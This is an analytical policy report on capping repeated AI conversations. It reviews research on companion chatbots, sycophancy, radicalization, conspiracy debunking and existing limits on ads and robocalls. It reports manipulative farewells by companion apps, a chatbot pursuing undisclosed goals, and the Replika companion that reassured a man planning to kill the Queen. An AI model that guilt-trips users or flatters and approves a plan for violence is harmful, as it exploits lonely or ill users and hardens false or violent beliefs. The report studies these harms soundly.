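An agent may lose more goodwill if its aims are revealed all at once. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults talk for a month with a companion called Day, then showed them the goals and strategies it had been following. Some felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. Even before they were shown this, some had felt pushed when Day kept pressing them to say more about their feelings. The study is too small to show how common either reaction would be.

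### Confidences and memory

Users readily tell chatbots about themselves. Kirk and colleagues' participants rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. Akbulut and colleagues found about three personal details per conversation in people's messages. The number grew by 0.16 a day when the chatbot had no information about its user and by 0.25 when it remembered earlier conversations. Yet people did not report confiding more in the chatbot with a memory, so they may not have noticed that they were telling it more.

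Memory otherwise made little difference. Kirk and colleagues found that it made the AI seem slightly more like a friend (by 3 points) and slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points), but did not improve people's wellbeing. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points higher on how well it knew them than those with a cold version did. Removing an agent's memory would therefore deprive a persuader of personal details but do little to prevent attachment.

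A user's account of her father's illness might be much more useful to an agent arguing about health policy than the survey answers that helped little in the UK persuasion experiments, but no experiment has compared the two.

### Reliance and dependence

Akbulut and colleagues' participants grew more willing to follow the chatbot's advice over the five days, whichever version they used. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. Those whose chatbot had a memory, and those whose chatbot had no information about them, also became less comfortable asking other people. If the same happened with political questions, users would hear less from friends and colleagues who might contradict the agent. However, the study was about personal relationships, and five days is a short time for people to stop turning to their friends.

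Adults who spent more time using ChatGPT in a four-week trial finished it lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for where they started on each measure. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers randomly assigned the 981 participants, who used ChatGPT every day, to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

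Participants chose how long to talk, and someone who is becoming lonely may well talk longer, so this does not show that the extra minutes caused the harm. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

Fang and colleagues also found that people with more trust in the chatbot tended to become more dependent on it. Among heavy users, discussing impersonal topics was associated with more dependence than discussing freely chosen ones. This suggests that an assistant people use for long stretches of ordinary work could create a bond even without intimate conversation.

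Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included the missing comparison group. They randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. But each group had only about 90 people, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

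Users with a stronger wish for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships with family and friends more, whether for better or worse. Guingrich and Graziano propose that the wish for company leads people to see a humanlike mind in the chatbot, and that seeing one then affects how they treat other people. This causal order is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational and comes only from Replika users. If it is right, results for the average user may not show how a chatbot affects the few people whom a cap would most need to protect.

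### Reluctance to leave

Some companion chatbots pressure users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested six popular apps by having a language model play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, the model exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative. For example, the companion said the user was leaving too soon, implied that it would suffer, or described grabbing the user's arm.

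The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing and run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. Companies can evidently build a companion app without them, so a design rule against these replies looks feasible.

Manipulative farewells keep people chatting, at least for a minute or so. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then showed each either a polite farewell or a manipulative one. After the polite farewell, people stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing first, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained the effect of this reply, while more coercive or needy replies kept people typing partly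 because they were angry. Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for the extra messages. Three-quarters of those who carried on said again that they wanted to leave, and many stayed polite while doing so.

A political agent could use the same tactics to delay a user who is trying to leave. In the contests between AI and human debaters, the AI made about 37 factual claims in six turns, so three or four extra turns might add about 20. If each doubling of the number of claims adds two or three points of opinion change, as it roughly did there, the delay would shift opinion by one or two points. The actual effect would probably be smaller, because a user who is trying to leave is unlikely to read as carefully as a paid participant. The tactics, especially the needy and coercive ones, also made people more likely to say that they would abandon the app.

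Ordinary design choices can make people use a chatbot for longer without any manipulation. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people whose chatbot had an expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for a neutral voice and 4.4 for text. A cap on minutes would limit the extra time whether it came from design or manipulation, but a cap on the number of conversations would not.

### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

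*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) lists relationship-seeking, persuasion and deception as the three core ways AI can influence people. Relationship-seeking could plausibly make persuasion more effective. Testing this would require measuring attachment and political opinions in the same people over time, and no study appears to have published results on both.

Kirk and colleagues have already collected much of the data. They have ratings of policy support from every debate and records of participants' weekly conversations with the AI about a moral dilemma and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Because the researchers assigned the AI's warmth at random, these data could show whether a warm agent persuades better than a cold one and whether its lead grows over the month. They planned these analyses in advance but kept the results on influence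 for a separate paper.

In the Italian dataset from Carrillo and colleagues, participants rated their trust in language models before each weekly conversation. Other researchers could use these ratings to check whether people whose trust rose went on to report larger changes of opinion. But the dataset has no measure of attachment.

The most direct evidence on attachment so far comes from Velez and colleagues, who found that stealth persuasion moved people who trusted the assistant slightly more than it moved others. If trust made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in 38% of such experiments. The effect was also larger among people who had used the assistant most before the persuasion began, but the researchers could not distinguish most of these subgroup differences from chance. Even if the gaps are real, people who trust the assistant or use it heavily may differ from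 others in many ways unrelated to it. A single open argument from an unfamiliar chatbot also moved opinion six times as much as eight weeks of asides moved the people who trusted their assistant.

Experiments with strangers suggest that warmth alone is not very persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, invented a city that was planning a flood barrier and told 407 people that experts recommended setting money aside for its risks. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. For some people it praised their questions and used emojis, and for some it explained its points through their job or hobbies.

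People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to adopt its view. But warmth and tailoring each made the assistant less persuasive, and an assistant with both was no more persuasive than a plain one. Neither had a detectable effect on persuasion through trust. Emojis in a first conversation are very different from months of companionship, so this result is stronger evidence that superficial friendliness doesn't increase persuasion than that attachment doesn't.

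Since persuasion in the debating experiments depended largely on the quantity of argument, even an agent that a user loves may need plenty of arguments. An experiment could separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the relationship. After a month of ordinary use, half the participants would hear the case for a policy from the agent they knew, and half would hear the same case from a new chatbot running on the same model. The difference in opinion change between the two groups would measure the effect of the relationship. If it were close to zero, attachment would matter only because it brings people back and keeps them talking, and a cap on the number of political conversations or the minutes spent on them would address that. If it were large, a single conversation could do considerable harm even under a strict cap.

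That experiment would still miss people whose agent agrees with them. When Kirk and colleagues raised the steering vector's multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5, a somewhat wider range than participants encountered, the model's score on tests of telling users what they want to hear rose from 37% to 89%. A very warm companion may therefore be bad at changing a user's mind but still make her surer of what she already thinks. Most persuasion experiments have the AI argue for an assigned position, often one the person rejects, so they provide little evidence about an attached user whose companion agrees with her every evening.

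## What radicalization research says about sustained personal contact

People who come to support political violence often spend time with others who agree with them, and researchers have studied whether this contact helps change their views. Radicalization is the process by which someone comes to support violence for a cause and, much more rarely, to commit it. In *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) estimate that fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever act on them violently. They therefore distinguish three outcomes, which are attitudes (thinking such violence is justified), intentions (being willing to take part) and behavior (taking part).

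By this definition, an extreme opinion alone isn't radical. A man whose companion chatbot responds sympathetically every evening to his complaints about a religious minority may grow very hostile, but he has radicalized only once he thinks attacks on the minority are justified. Even then, he will almost certainly never attack anyone. If lawmakers capped political conversations with chatbots to prevent terrorism, the cap would therefore almost entirely affect people who were never going to commit it.

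### Ties, isolation, commitment and identity

Wolfowicz and colleagues combined 127 studies of what distinguishes radicalized people from others. They report each relationship as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so an r of .17 corresponds to about 3% and an r of .52 to about 27%.

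| Factor | Outcome | r |
|---|---|---|
| Few social contacts | Attitudes | .16 |
| Friends who support or engage in deviance, including radicalism | Attitudes | .17 |
| Friends mostly of one's own background | Attitudes | .31 |
| Past legal activism | Intentions | .33 |
| Commitment to a cause | Intentions | .43 |
| Identity fusion (feeling at one with a group) | Intentions | .52 |
| Radical family members | Behavior | .18 |
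| Friends who support or engage in deviance, including radicalism | Behavior | .30 |
| Online contact with extremists | Behavior | .31 |
| Previous imprisonment | Behavior | .63 |

Personal ties are linked to radicalization, but less strongly than a criminal past is. Having few social contacts is less strongly linked to radical attitudes than having friends who are all alike. If that difference is real, an agent that always agrees with its user could be a problem even for someone with a busy social life, because it adds another source of agreement. However, the estimate for similar friends rests on only three results, and its margin of error overlaps with the one for having few contacts.

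The figures for activism and commitment are consistent with people moving towards violence by degrees, but they don't show that radicals pass through a fixed sequence of stages. Wolfowicz and colleagues describe a widely used model in which McCauley and Moskalenko deliberately specify no path from opinion to action. Most activists never become violent, so a user talking about politics more and more, or joining a campaign, is very weak evidence of danger.

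Feeling fused with a group has the strongest relationship with violent intentions. Merely identifying with a group is related more weakly, with a correlation of .25 with violent intentions and .07 with radical attitudes. This may limit what an AI agent can do by itself, because it can praise a movement but can't be a fellow member who shares the risks and whose respect a recruit wants to earn.

Nearly all of these studies surveyed people once, so they can't show whether people adopt their friends' views or choose friends who already share theirs. The few studies that followed people over time covered too short a period to settle the question. Some studies of violent offenders measured factors that were present before the crime, but a third factor, such as low self-control, could still lead a person both to bad company and to violence. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that changing one of these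 factors would not necessarily change the outcome, and a cap on conversations is an attempt to change one. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2020, before today's chatbots.

### Radical material online

Experiments could establish cause, but they are scarce. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) found 49 observational studies and four experimental ones. In the experiments, a single exposure to material that researchers expected to radicalize people increased radical attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.19. Among people with aggressive personalities, the increase was 0.13 SD.

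The observational studies show a much closer relationship. Seeing radical content online correlated at .24 with radical attitudes and .23 with radical behavior. For active exposure, such as posting the content or discussing it with others, the correlations were .22 and .28. Ordinary television viewing correlated at only .01 with attitudes, so media use in itself is not the problem.

An r of .24 corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation between equal-sized exposed and unexposed groups, which is about six times the effect in the experiments. Repetition could explain the gap, since people outside a laboratory may see such material for years. But people who already sympathise with a movement also seek out its videos and forums, which would produce the same correlation even if the content persuaded nobody. Wolfowicz and colleagues rate most of the evidence as low quality,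 and it can't separate these explanations.

Conversation with an agent is closer to active exposure than to watching a video. Extremist forums let curious newcomers ask experienced members questions, and an agent could answer the same questions privately at any hour. The correlation for active exposure is a reason to study such conversations, but active exposure includes contact with real extremists, who can also offer friendship, instructions and a role in a plot.

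### Jaswant Singh Chail and his Replika companion

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had created an AI companion called Sarai on the app Replika. According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, he and Sarai exchanged more than 5,000 messages, which is over 200 a day.

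In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge recounts that Chail told a psychiatrist he had conceived the plan early in 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. Chail applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and considered joining the Grenadier Guards, partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so he had both the aim and the weapon before he first messaged Sarai.

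On 5 December he told Sarai he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he said on 11 December that he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Two days later he asked whether he was mad or delusional, and it said it didn't think so. On 17 December he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On 22 December he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

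One of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given him. Chail told the same psychiatrist that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive. The prosecution's psychiatrist thought the app's supportive programming might have reinforced Chail's intentions, but believed Chail still knew he was talking to an AI. Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by the time he reached the castle, but had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, to begin in hospital, and a further five on licence.

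One of Sarai's messages may also have helped to stop Chail from trying to kill the Queen. Chail told police that while hiding in the grounds he remembered the message that his purpose was to live, decided that he was not a killer and walked up to the officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan.

The case shows that a companion could respond approvingly to an explicit plan to kill, and that an isolated and mentally ill user could give its replies great weight. Chail wrote that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, so nobody else was in a position to object. Nobody can know whether, without the app, he would have lost his nerve in early December or gone to Windsor anyway. One case also can't show how often chatbots encourage violence. Journalists and courts examine the messages of people who carry out a plan, but there is no court record when a companion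 talks a user out of one.

Sarai apparently never argued for killing the Queen, and most of what Hilliard quotes is about love, death and purpose. A cap on political conversations might not have counted these exchanges as political. If it had, it could have removed the message that Chail remembered as well as the ones that reassured him. A design rule against approving of a stated plan for violence would have suited this case much better.

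### How agreement can make a user more certain

Sarai's reassurance is an extreme example of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users whether or not they should. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes how sycophancy can reinforce itself. A user suggests that something is true, and the agent affirms it. The user becomes more confident and returns with a bolder version, which the agent also affirms. The article reports a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can end up certain of something false.

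Even a rational person could be misled this way. Suppose a woman thinks her town council is equally likely to be corrupt or honest, and that she would be twice as likely to see a damning story if it were corrupt. One story moves her odds of corruption from 1:1 to 2:1. Five independent stories move them to 32:1, so she is 97% sure. That would be correct if she had come across the stories by chance. But if an agent picked them to fit her suspicion, and could have found five about an honest council too, they are not evidence either way and she should still be at 50%. She calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that the agent was giving her a fair sample.

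*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops this argument formally and tests it with a puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about numbers. An unmodified GPT chatbot behaved indistinguishably from one instructed to supply examples that confirmed the user's guess. The 105 people who used the unmodified chatbot became 5.4 points more confident between the first and third rounds, a modest increase of 0.24 SD. Other participants received random examples that obeyed the true rule, which often contradicted their expectations. The puzzle involved beliefs that matter little to most people's identity.

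In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose them when they could. They also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, so a user is unlikely to notice that she is getting only one side.

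The one-sided selection of facts made people's views more extreme and more certain, whereas their enjoyment came from being validated. It should therefore be possible to build a companion that is warm about a user's feelings and still gives her the facts against her view. It is less clear whether people would keep using it, because the challenging chatbots seemed biased to them.

Personal grievances can harden in a similar way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. After a single interaction with a sycophantic model, people were less willing to take responsibility for a dispute and repair it. In one version of the experiment, described in the paper's 2025 preprint, that interaction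 was an eight-round discussion of a real conflict from their own lives. These disputes were personal rather than political, but anger and a sense of injustice correlate with violent intentions in the radicalization studies (.40 and .28, respectively), so an agent that reliably takes the user's side in a quarrel deserves some attention here too.

An agreeable agent might also weaken a user's ties to people who could correct what it says. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports the effect in its title, based on studies that compared an AI designed to support users' views with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. Users who find their friends tiring by comparison may hear fewer objections from them. But finding friends tiring is very different from dropping them, and social isolation is only weakly related to radical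 attitudes.

A cap on repeated conversations would do little to keep political views from becoming more extreme, because a brief conversation was enough to have that effect. A rule about the balance of facts would apply from the first conversation.

### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

AI agents can also talk people out of extreme beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand published two experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI then answered those reasons with evidence. Belief fell by 0.79 SD in one experiment and 1.15 SD in the other, although many psychologists had thought committed believers hardly respond to evidence. Later results are smaller but still large by the standards of the field. Velez and colleagues cite a November 2026 review, the AI Trials Observatory, in which the average effect over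 nine trials was 0.45 SD. This is somewhat more than the effect of their own overt conversation about basic income.

The same three researchers have since tested which part of the conversation reduces belief. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 US adults that removed possible causes one at a time. The reduction in belief persisted when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or instructed the AI to inform instead of persuade. It also persisted when the AI's replies were half as long and when a single tailored message replaced the whole conversation. Only telling the AI to persuade without evidence or argument substantially weakened the effect.

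The first of the two experiments had an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved the effect, so it may have missed smaller reductions. Even so, the results are encouraging for anyone who wants a cap that doesn't hinder such conversations. If one tailored message produces most of the effect, a limit of one conversation a week on a given topic would still allow it. A moderate limit on length might also weaken the effect only slightly, but a severe one could weaken it more, since the AI in the debating experiments lost its advantage once its messages were short and slow.

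Conversation may not be necessary to change a person's belief. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compared debunking conversations with irrelevant ones and with a plain list of information. In its first experiment, the debunking conversations reduced people's belief in their own theory more than the irrelevant ones did, even under pessimistic assumptions about participants who dropped out. They also reduced it more than the list did, but that difference did not hold under the same assumptions. Only 96 people received the list, so the experiment can't rule out that conversation works better.

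Chatbots can also reduce hostility between political parties. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue with a chatbot that took on a party identity. Polarization fell when the chatbot defied expectations, either by disagreeing with a participant from its own party or by agreeing with one from the other party. An agent that only repeated the views of its user's side would not give the user either experience.

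These trials are also limited as evidence about extremism. The participants were members of the public who took online surveys and could name a conspiracy theory they found convincing, which is very different from supporting violence. Someone deep in an extremist movement might refuse to talk to a chatbot that contradicts him. The participants were also paid to hear the other side, whereas Rathje and colleagues found that people tend to prefer an agent that agrees with them when they can choose. In everyday use, then, a cap might stop many more conversations that reinforce a view than correct one. But the corrective conversations could matter a great deal to the few people who have them, especially those who are starting to doubt a movement and can't safely tell their friends inside it.

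Testing whether such conversations prevent violence would be very hard. Suppose that 1% of people with radical views would otherwise commit violence, and that talking with a chatbot halved that share. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 4,700 such people in each of two groups and would have to follow them for years. A realistic trial would have to measure attitudes instead, but radical attitudes correlate at only .30 with radical behavior.

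## Existing limits on advertising, calls and other repeated contact

Lawmakers limited television advertising and recorded phone calls without proving that repetition persuades anyone. Most of these limits protect people's time and peace at home, and senders who stay within them can say what they like. They therefore offer evidence on whether a cap on contact is workable, but little on whether it would change anyone's opinions.

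### Frequency capping in online advertising

Advertisers often limit how many times one person sees the same advertisement online, a practice called frequency capping. Suppose a campaign sets a cap of five a week. When a voter opens a news page, her browser sends the advertising company an identifier, typically a number stored in a small file called a cookie. The company looks up how many times it has shown the campaign's advertisement to that identifier in the past seven days. If the count is below five, the advertisement can compete for the space on the page. Otherwise, she sees something else.

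No law makes advertisers limit how often one person sees an ad. They do it because they usually pay for each showing, and the twentieth showing to one person tends to achieve less than the first showing to another. A budget for a million showings can reach 50,000 people twenty times each, or 200,000 people five times each. A campaign using a chatbot has much less reason to limit itself, because an extra conversation with one voter costs little and doesn't prevent the chatbot from talking to a new one.

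The counter fails because it counts identifiers, and one person can have several. A voter with a phone, a laptop and a tablet may look like three people, so a cap of five showings allows fifteen. If the campaign also buys space through three companies that don't share their counts, the cap allows 45. Deleting cookies resets the count. Safari and Firefox block many of the cookies that identify a browser across websites, and since 2021 Apple has made apps ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps. These protections improve privacy but make it harder to count how often one person has seen an ad. A shared television causes the opposite error, since one viewer can use up the whole family's allowance.

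Companies that require people to log in can count their contacts with each person across devices, but only within their own services. Many AI agents require a login, so a deployer could easily count one user's conversations on her phone and laptop, but it wouldn't know what she had discussed with another company's agent. To cap her total exposure, companies would have to share records of who talks about politics with which chatbot, and sharing them could be a more serious intrusion than the persuasion.

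No law appears to cap the number of political advertisements one person may see. The EU's rules on political advertising restrict targeting and require disclosure, but set no such cap. Some countries limit campaign spending, which reduces how much advertising a party can buy, but the party can still aim most of it at the same few thousand undecided voters.

### Minutes and slots on television

EU law limits television advertising to 20% of the time between 6:00 and 18:00 (144 minutes) and 20% of the time between 18:00 and midnight (72 minutes). These limits don't cover broadcasters' announcements about their own programmes, sponsorship announcements or product placement. There is no limit between midnight and 6:00.

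Until the EU revised the rule in 2018, the 20% advertising limit applied to each clock hour, which allowed 12 minutes. Now a broadcaster can show fewer advertisements at 18:00 and more in the hour when most people are watching. Any cap with a long counting period has this weakness. If an AI agent could start 30 political conversations a month, a campaign could save all of them for the last few days before a vote.

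In the United States, programmes for children aged 12 and under may carry up to 10.5 minutes of advertising an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays, according to a consumer guide from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones. The limits don't apply to public stations because they generally can't show commercials. Congress set the limits in 1990. The FCC may change them after consulting the public and showing a need, according to PolicyRisk's *Standards for Children's Television Programming*, a copy of the statute updated in April 2026.

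Even a limit measured in minutes has to define what counts as advertising. Under the FCC's *Commercial limits in children's programs* (2017), a web address shown during a programme is left out of the count only if the website meets several conditions, such as offering a substantial amount of noncommercial content. Without these conditions, a station could stay within its 12 minutes and still send children to an online shop.

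Stations keep the records, and anyone with a recording can check them. The FCC has also enforced the limits. In 2004 Viacom, which owned the children's channel Nickelodeon, agreed to pay $1 million after exceeding them hundreds of times. This is decent evidence that a regulator can enforce a numerical limit on broadcasters, but it doesn't show that children are better off with 12 minutes an hour than with 15. The limits apply to each channel rather than each viewer, so a child who watches for four hours on a weekday can see 48 minutes of commercials without any station breaking the rule.

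The United Kingdom bans paid political advertising on television and radio. Broadcasters instead give parties free slots before an election, called party election broadcasts. They decide how many each party gets under rules set by Ofcom, the communications regulator, based partly on the party's past and current support. A smaller party generally qualifies for a slot in a general election if it contests at least a sixth of the seats in a nation such as Scotland. On television, each party chooses a length of 2 minutes 40 seconds, 3 minutes 40 seconds or 4 minutes 40 seconds.

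Because the ban covers everyone, wealthy supporters can't get around a party's ration of broadcasts by founding a new group and buying airtime. The system succeeds in keeping paid party commercials off British television. But it doesn't cover the internet, where parties can buy as many advertisements as the spending limits allow. It also doesn't track how many broadcasts a particular viewer sees.

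### Three recorded calls in 30 days

The closest existing rule to a cap on AI persuasion is an American limit on phone calls. Callers with a non-commercial purpose may make up to three calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice to a home line in any 30 consecutive days without consent, and they must stop if the person asks. These conditions appear in *Delivery restrictions* in the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations, as of 20 July 2026. The limit took effect on 20 July 2023, according to Venable's *New FCC Robocall Rules for Nonprofit and Political Calls Begin July 20* (2023).

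The limit applies to political callers, as the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules* confirms. The FCC also treats AI-generated voices as artificial, so a campaign whose voice agent calls home lines about a ballot measure already seems to face a cap of three calls a month per household, unless someone there agrees to more. Each call can still last as long as the voter stays on the line. For calls to mobile phones, political callers need prior consent to use an artificial voice at all.

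In 2019 Congress told the FCC to limit the number of these calls but let the regulator choose the number. The FCC (2021) chose three calls a month, reasoning that this would give callers several opportunities to convey their message. When some callers asked it to reconsider, it kept the limit as a balance between useful information and unwanted interruptions, according to JD Supra's *FCC Acts on Pending Reconsideration Petitions of its 2020 TCPA Exemptions Order*. The same reasoning could support a limit of two calls or five. A cap on AI persuasion would probably need a better argument for its number, since it would be meant to protect people's judgement as well as spare them interruptions.

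The same regulations set different limits for other automated messages sent without consent:

| Message | Limit |
|---|---|
| Non-commercial call to a home line, including political calls | 3 in any 30 days |
| Health-care message to a patient | 1 a day and 3 a week |
| Bank's fraud or data-breach alert to a mobile phone | 3 per event over three days |
| Delivery company's notice to a mobile phone | 1 per package, with up to 2 more if a required signature is missed |

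A patient can receive about 13 health messages in 30 days, more than four times the allowance for political calls. But messages to mobile phones must have narrow purposes, can't include advertising, and are generally limited to one minute or 160 characters. A length limit could matter more for an AI agent than for a recording, since the AI in the debating experiments lost much of its advantage when its messages were short and slow.

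The FCC's rolling period stops callers from using two months' allowances back to back. If the limit applied to calendar months, a campaign could have called a voter on 29, 30 and 31 October and again on 1, 2 and 3 November 2026, making six calls in the six days up to and including the midterm elections. With a rolling period, the campaign has to wait until 30 days after the first call to make a fourth.

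The limit applies to each caller separately, which leaves a larger loophole. Ten allied groups can make three calls each, so a household can receive 30 recorded calls for the same candidate. The limit doesn't apply to volunteers who dial and speak for themselves, so American law already treats a machine voice differently from a human one delivering the same political message. Exempting volunteers makes sense for phone calls, because each one has time to call only a limited number of people.

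There is little evidence on how well the limit works. The FCC still receives more complaints about illegal robocalls than about anything else, according to its draft order *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), and Americans get billions of them a month, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*. These figures don't measure whether campaigns keep to three calls, because fraudsters ignore any cap. Callers keep their own count, and a voter would have to keep track of her calls to notice a fourth.

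Penalties can be heavy when the FCC does act. In 2020 two political hoaxers made recorded calls falsely warning that voting by mail would expose people to debt collectors and the police. The FCC fined them $5,134,500 for 1,141 calls, or $4,500 each, according to JD Supra. The fine was for calling mobile phones without consent, not for calling too often. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people received the calls, so the fine covered only a small share of the calls.

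### A cap offered in place of consent

In August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI-generated voices in calls to mobile phones without prior consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) reports that the group offered to accept the conditions that apply to such calls to home lines, including the limit of three calls in 30 days and an automated way to opt out. The request was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms.

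Club for Growth wants to use AI calling tools to reach more voters, including in more languages. Its president, David McIntosh, told the Associated Press that a conversation with a voter deserves at least as much constitutional protection as a delivery notice. But the exemption for delivery notices allows only one short message about a package the recipient is expecting, which weakens the comparison. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner who opposes the request, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that an interruption is just as harmful when it is political, and objected to the lack of a workable definition.

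This cap would loosen the law for mobile phones, because each caller could make up to three calls without consent instead of none. Lawmakers who want to limit AI persuasion should watch for the same trade. A company might accept a generous cap on its agent's political messages if the law then let the agent send them without asking recipients first.

The right to opt out of automated calls has become somewhat weaker. Until 25 November 2026, people could withdraw their consent in any reasonable way. Since then, callers have been able to name a single method, such as a website or a reply of "stop", according to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. They may also treat a refusal of one kind of informational message as applying only to that kind. The FCC counts any message without advertising or telemarketing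 as informational, so a campaign might stop sending polls to someone who objects to them but continue sending its other messages.

### Debt collectors and the week after a conversation

The American rule on debt collection distinguishes attempts at contact from conversations. ACA International, a trade association for collectors, quotes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's explanation. The law presumes that a collector is complying if it calls a person about a particular debt no more than seven times in seven days and doesn't call about that debt for seven days after a conversation. A collector that breaks either condition is presumed to be harassing the person.

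These are presumptions, not a cap, according to a CFPB statement reprinted by Collection Advisor. A court can find that six calls were harassment if the circumstances were bad enough, or that an eighth was justified. This flexibility is useful because the number of contacts is only a rough guide to harm, as it is with political conversations, but neither side can be sure of the result in advance.

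The collector counts its own calls. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) excludes calls that don't connect and calls made within a week of the person's consent. Because the rule counts each debt separately, someone with three debts could get 21 calls a week. The rule also doesn't count contact through other channels. In an example from the CFPB, a collector makes seven unanswered calls in a week and sends several unwanted emails, but is still presumed to comply with the call limit. The emails don't count toward the seven, though the general ban on harassment still covers them. An agent that can switch between chat, voice and email could avoid a narrowly written cap in the same way.

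### Reminders for gamblers

Some gambling sites interrupt long sessions with a message showing the time elapsed or the number of games played. The site's own software keeps the count, and the player can dismiss the message and continue. These reminders are among the few measures in this area that researchers have tested on real customers who, like chatbot users, started the session themselves.

Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014), in *Is "pop-up" messaging in online slot machine gambling effective as a responsible gambling strategy?*, studied an online casino that began showing a message after 1,000 consecutive slot games. The samples from before and after the change each included about 4,200 sessions that reached that point. Five sessions ended there before the change, and 45 did afterwards. The message apparently made stopping nine times as common, but play still continued in about 99%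 of the later sessions.

Better wording helped a little. In a 2015 study by Auer and Griffiths, 0.67% of sessions ended after a plain message, compared with 1.39% after a message which added that few people play for so long and that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time. Neither study assigned players to the messages at random, though there are few other explanations for why people would stop at exactly the thousandth game.

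Reminders look more effective in a 2021 review by Bjørseth and colleagues, which covered 18 studies and found an average effect on gambling behaviour of about half a standard deviation. Many of those studies took place in laboratories, where people may have less desire to keep gambling, so the casino results are probably a better guide to how a reminder would affect someone absorbed in a nightly conversation with an AI agent.

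### Which features suit a conversation

Apart from the gambling reminders, these measures restrict contact that the sender starts, and the phone rule removes its limit once the recipient consents. If lawmakers applied the same logic to an AI agent, a user who opened her companion app every evening and asked about the election would have agreed to each conversation, and no cap would apply. But messages that the agent starts, such as a notification asking whether she has thought any more about the ballot measure, are much like phone calls, and the deployer can count them just as easily.

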